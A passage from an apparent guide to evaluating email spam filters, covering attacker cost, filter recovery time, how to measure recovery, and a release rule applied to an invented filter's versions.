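Cost and recovery time are most useful together. At 1,000 copies a minute, a spammer who spends $2 and 20 minutes of work gets about 25,000 messages delivered in a typical campaign and 240,000 in one where the filter recovers slowly. If the filter recovered within a minute, the spammer would get only 1,000 delivered, and each would cost 25 times as much as in a typical campaign, even with the same attack success rate.

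Recovery time is the hardest figure to measure. A tester can send copies of a spam message that got past the filter to test mailboxes at regular intervals and record when the filter starts to catch them. But many filters learn partly from users' reports, and nobody reports mail in a test mailbox, so this method may make recovery look too slow. Following real campaigns that reach honeypots avoids sending test spam, but honeypots have no users to report the messages either. It is best to state which method produced the figure.

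An operator can still use this format to make a yes-or-no decision about releasing a version. The operator could reject a version if its false-positive interval extends above 0.15%, or if any attack success rate has risen more than 10 points since the previous month. The invented filter's April version would fail on both kinds of rewriting. Its June version would pass, although a spammer with 20 test messages could still get 61% of altered spam through. The operator would have to decide separately whether that is acceptable.
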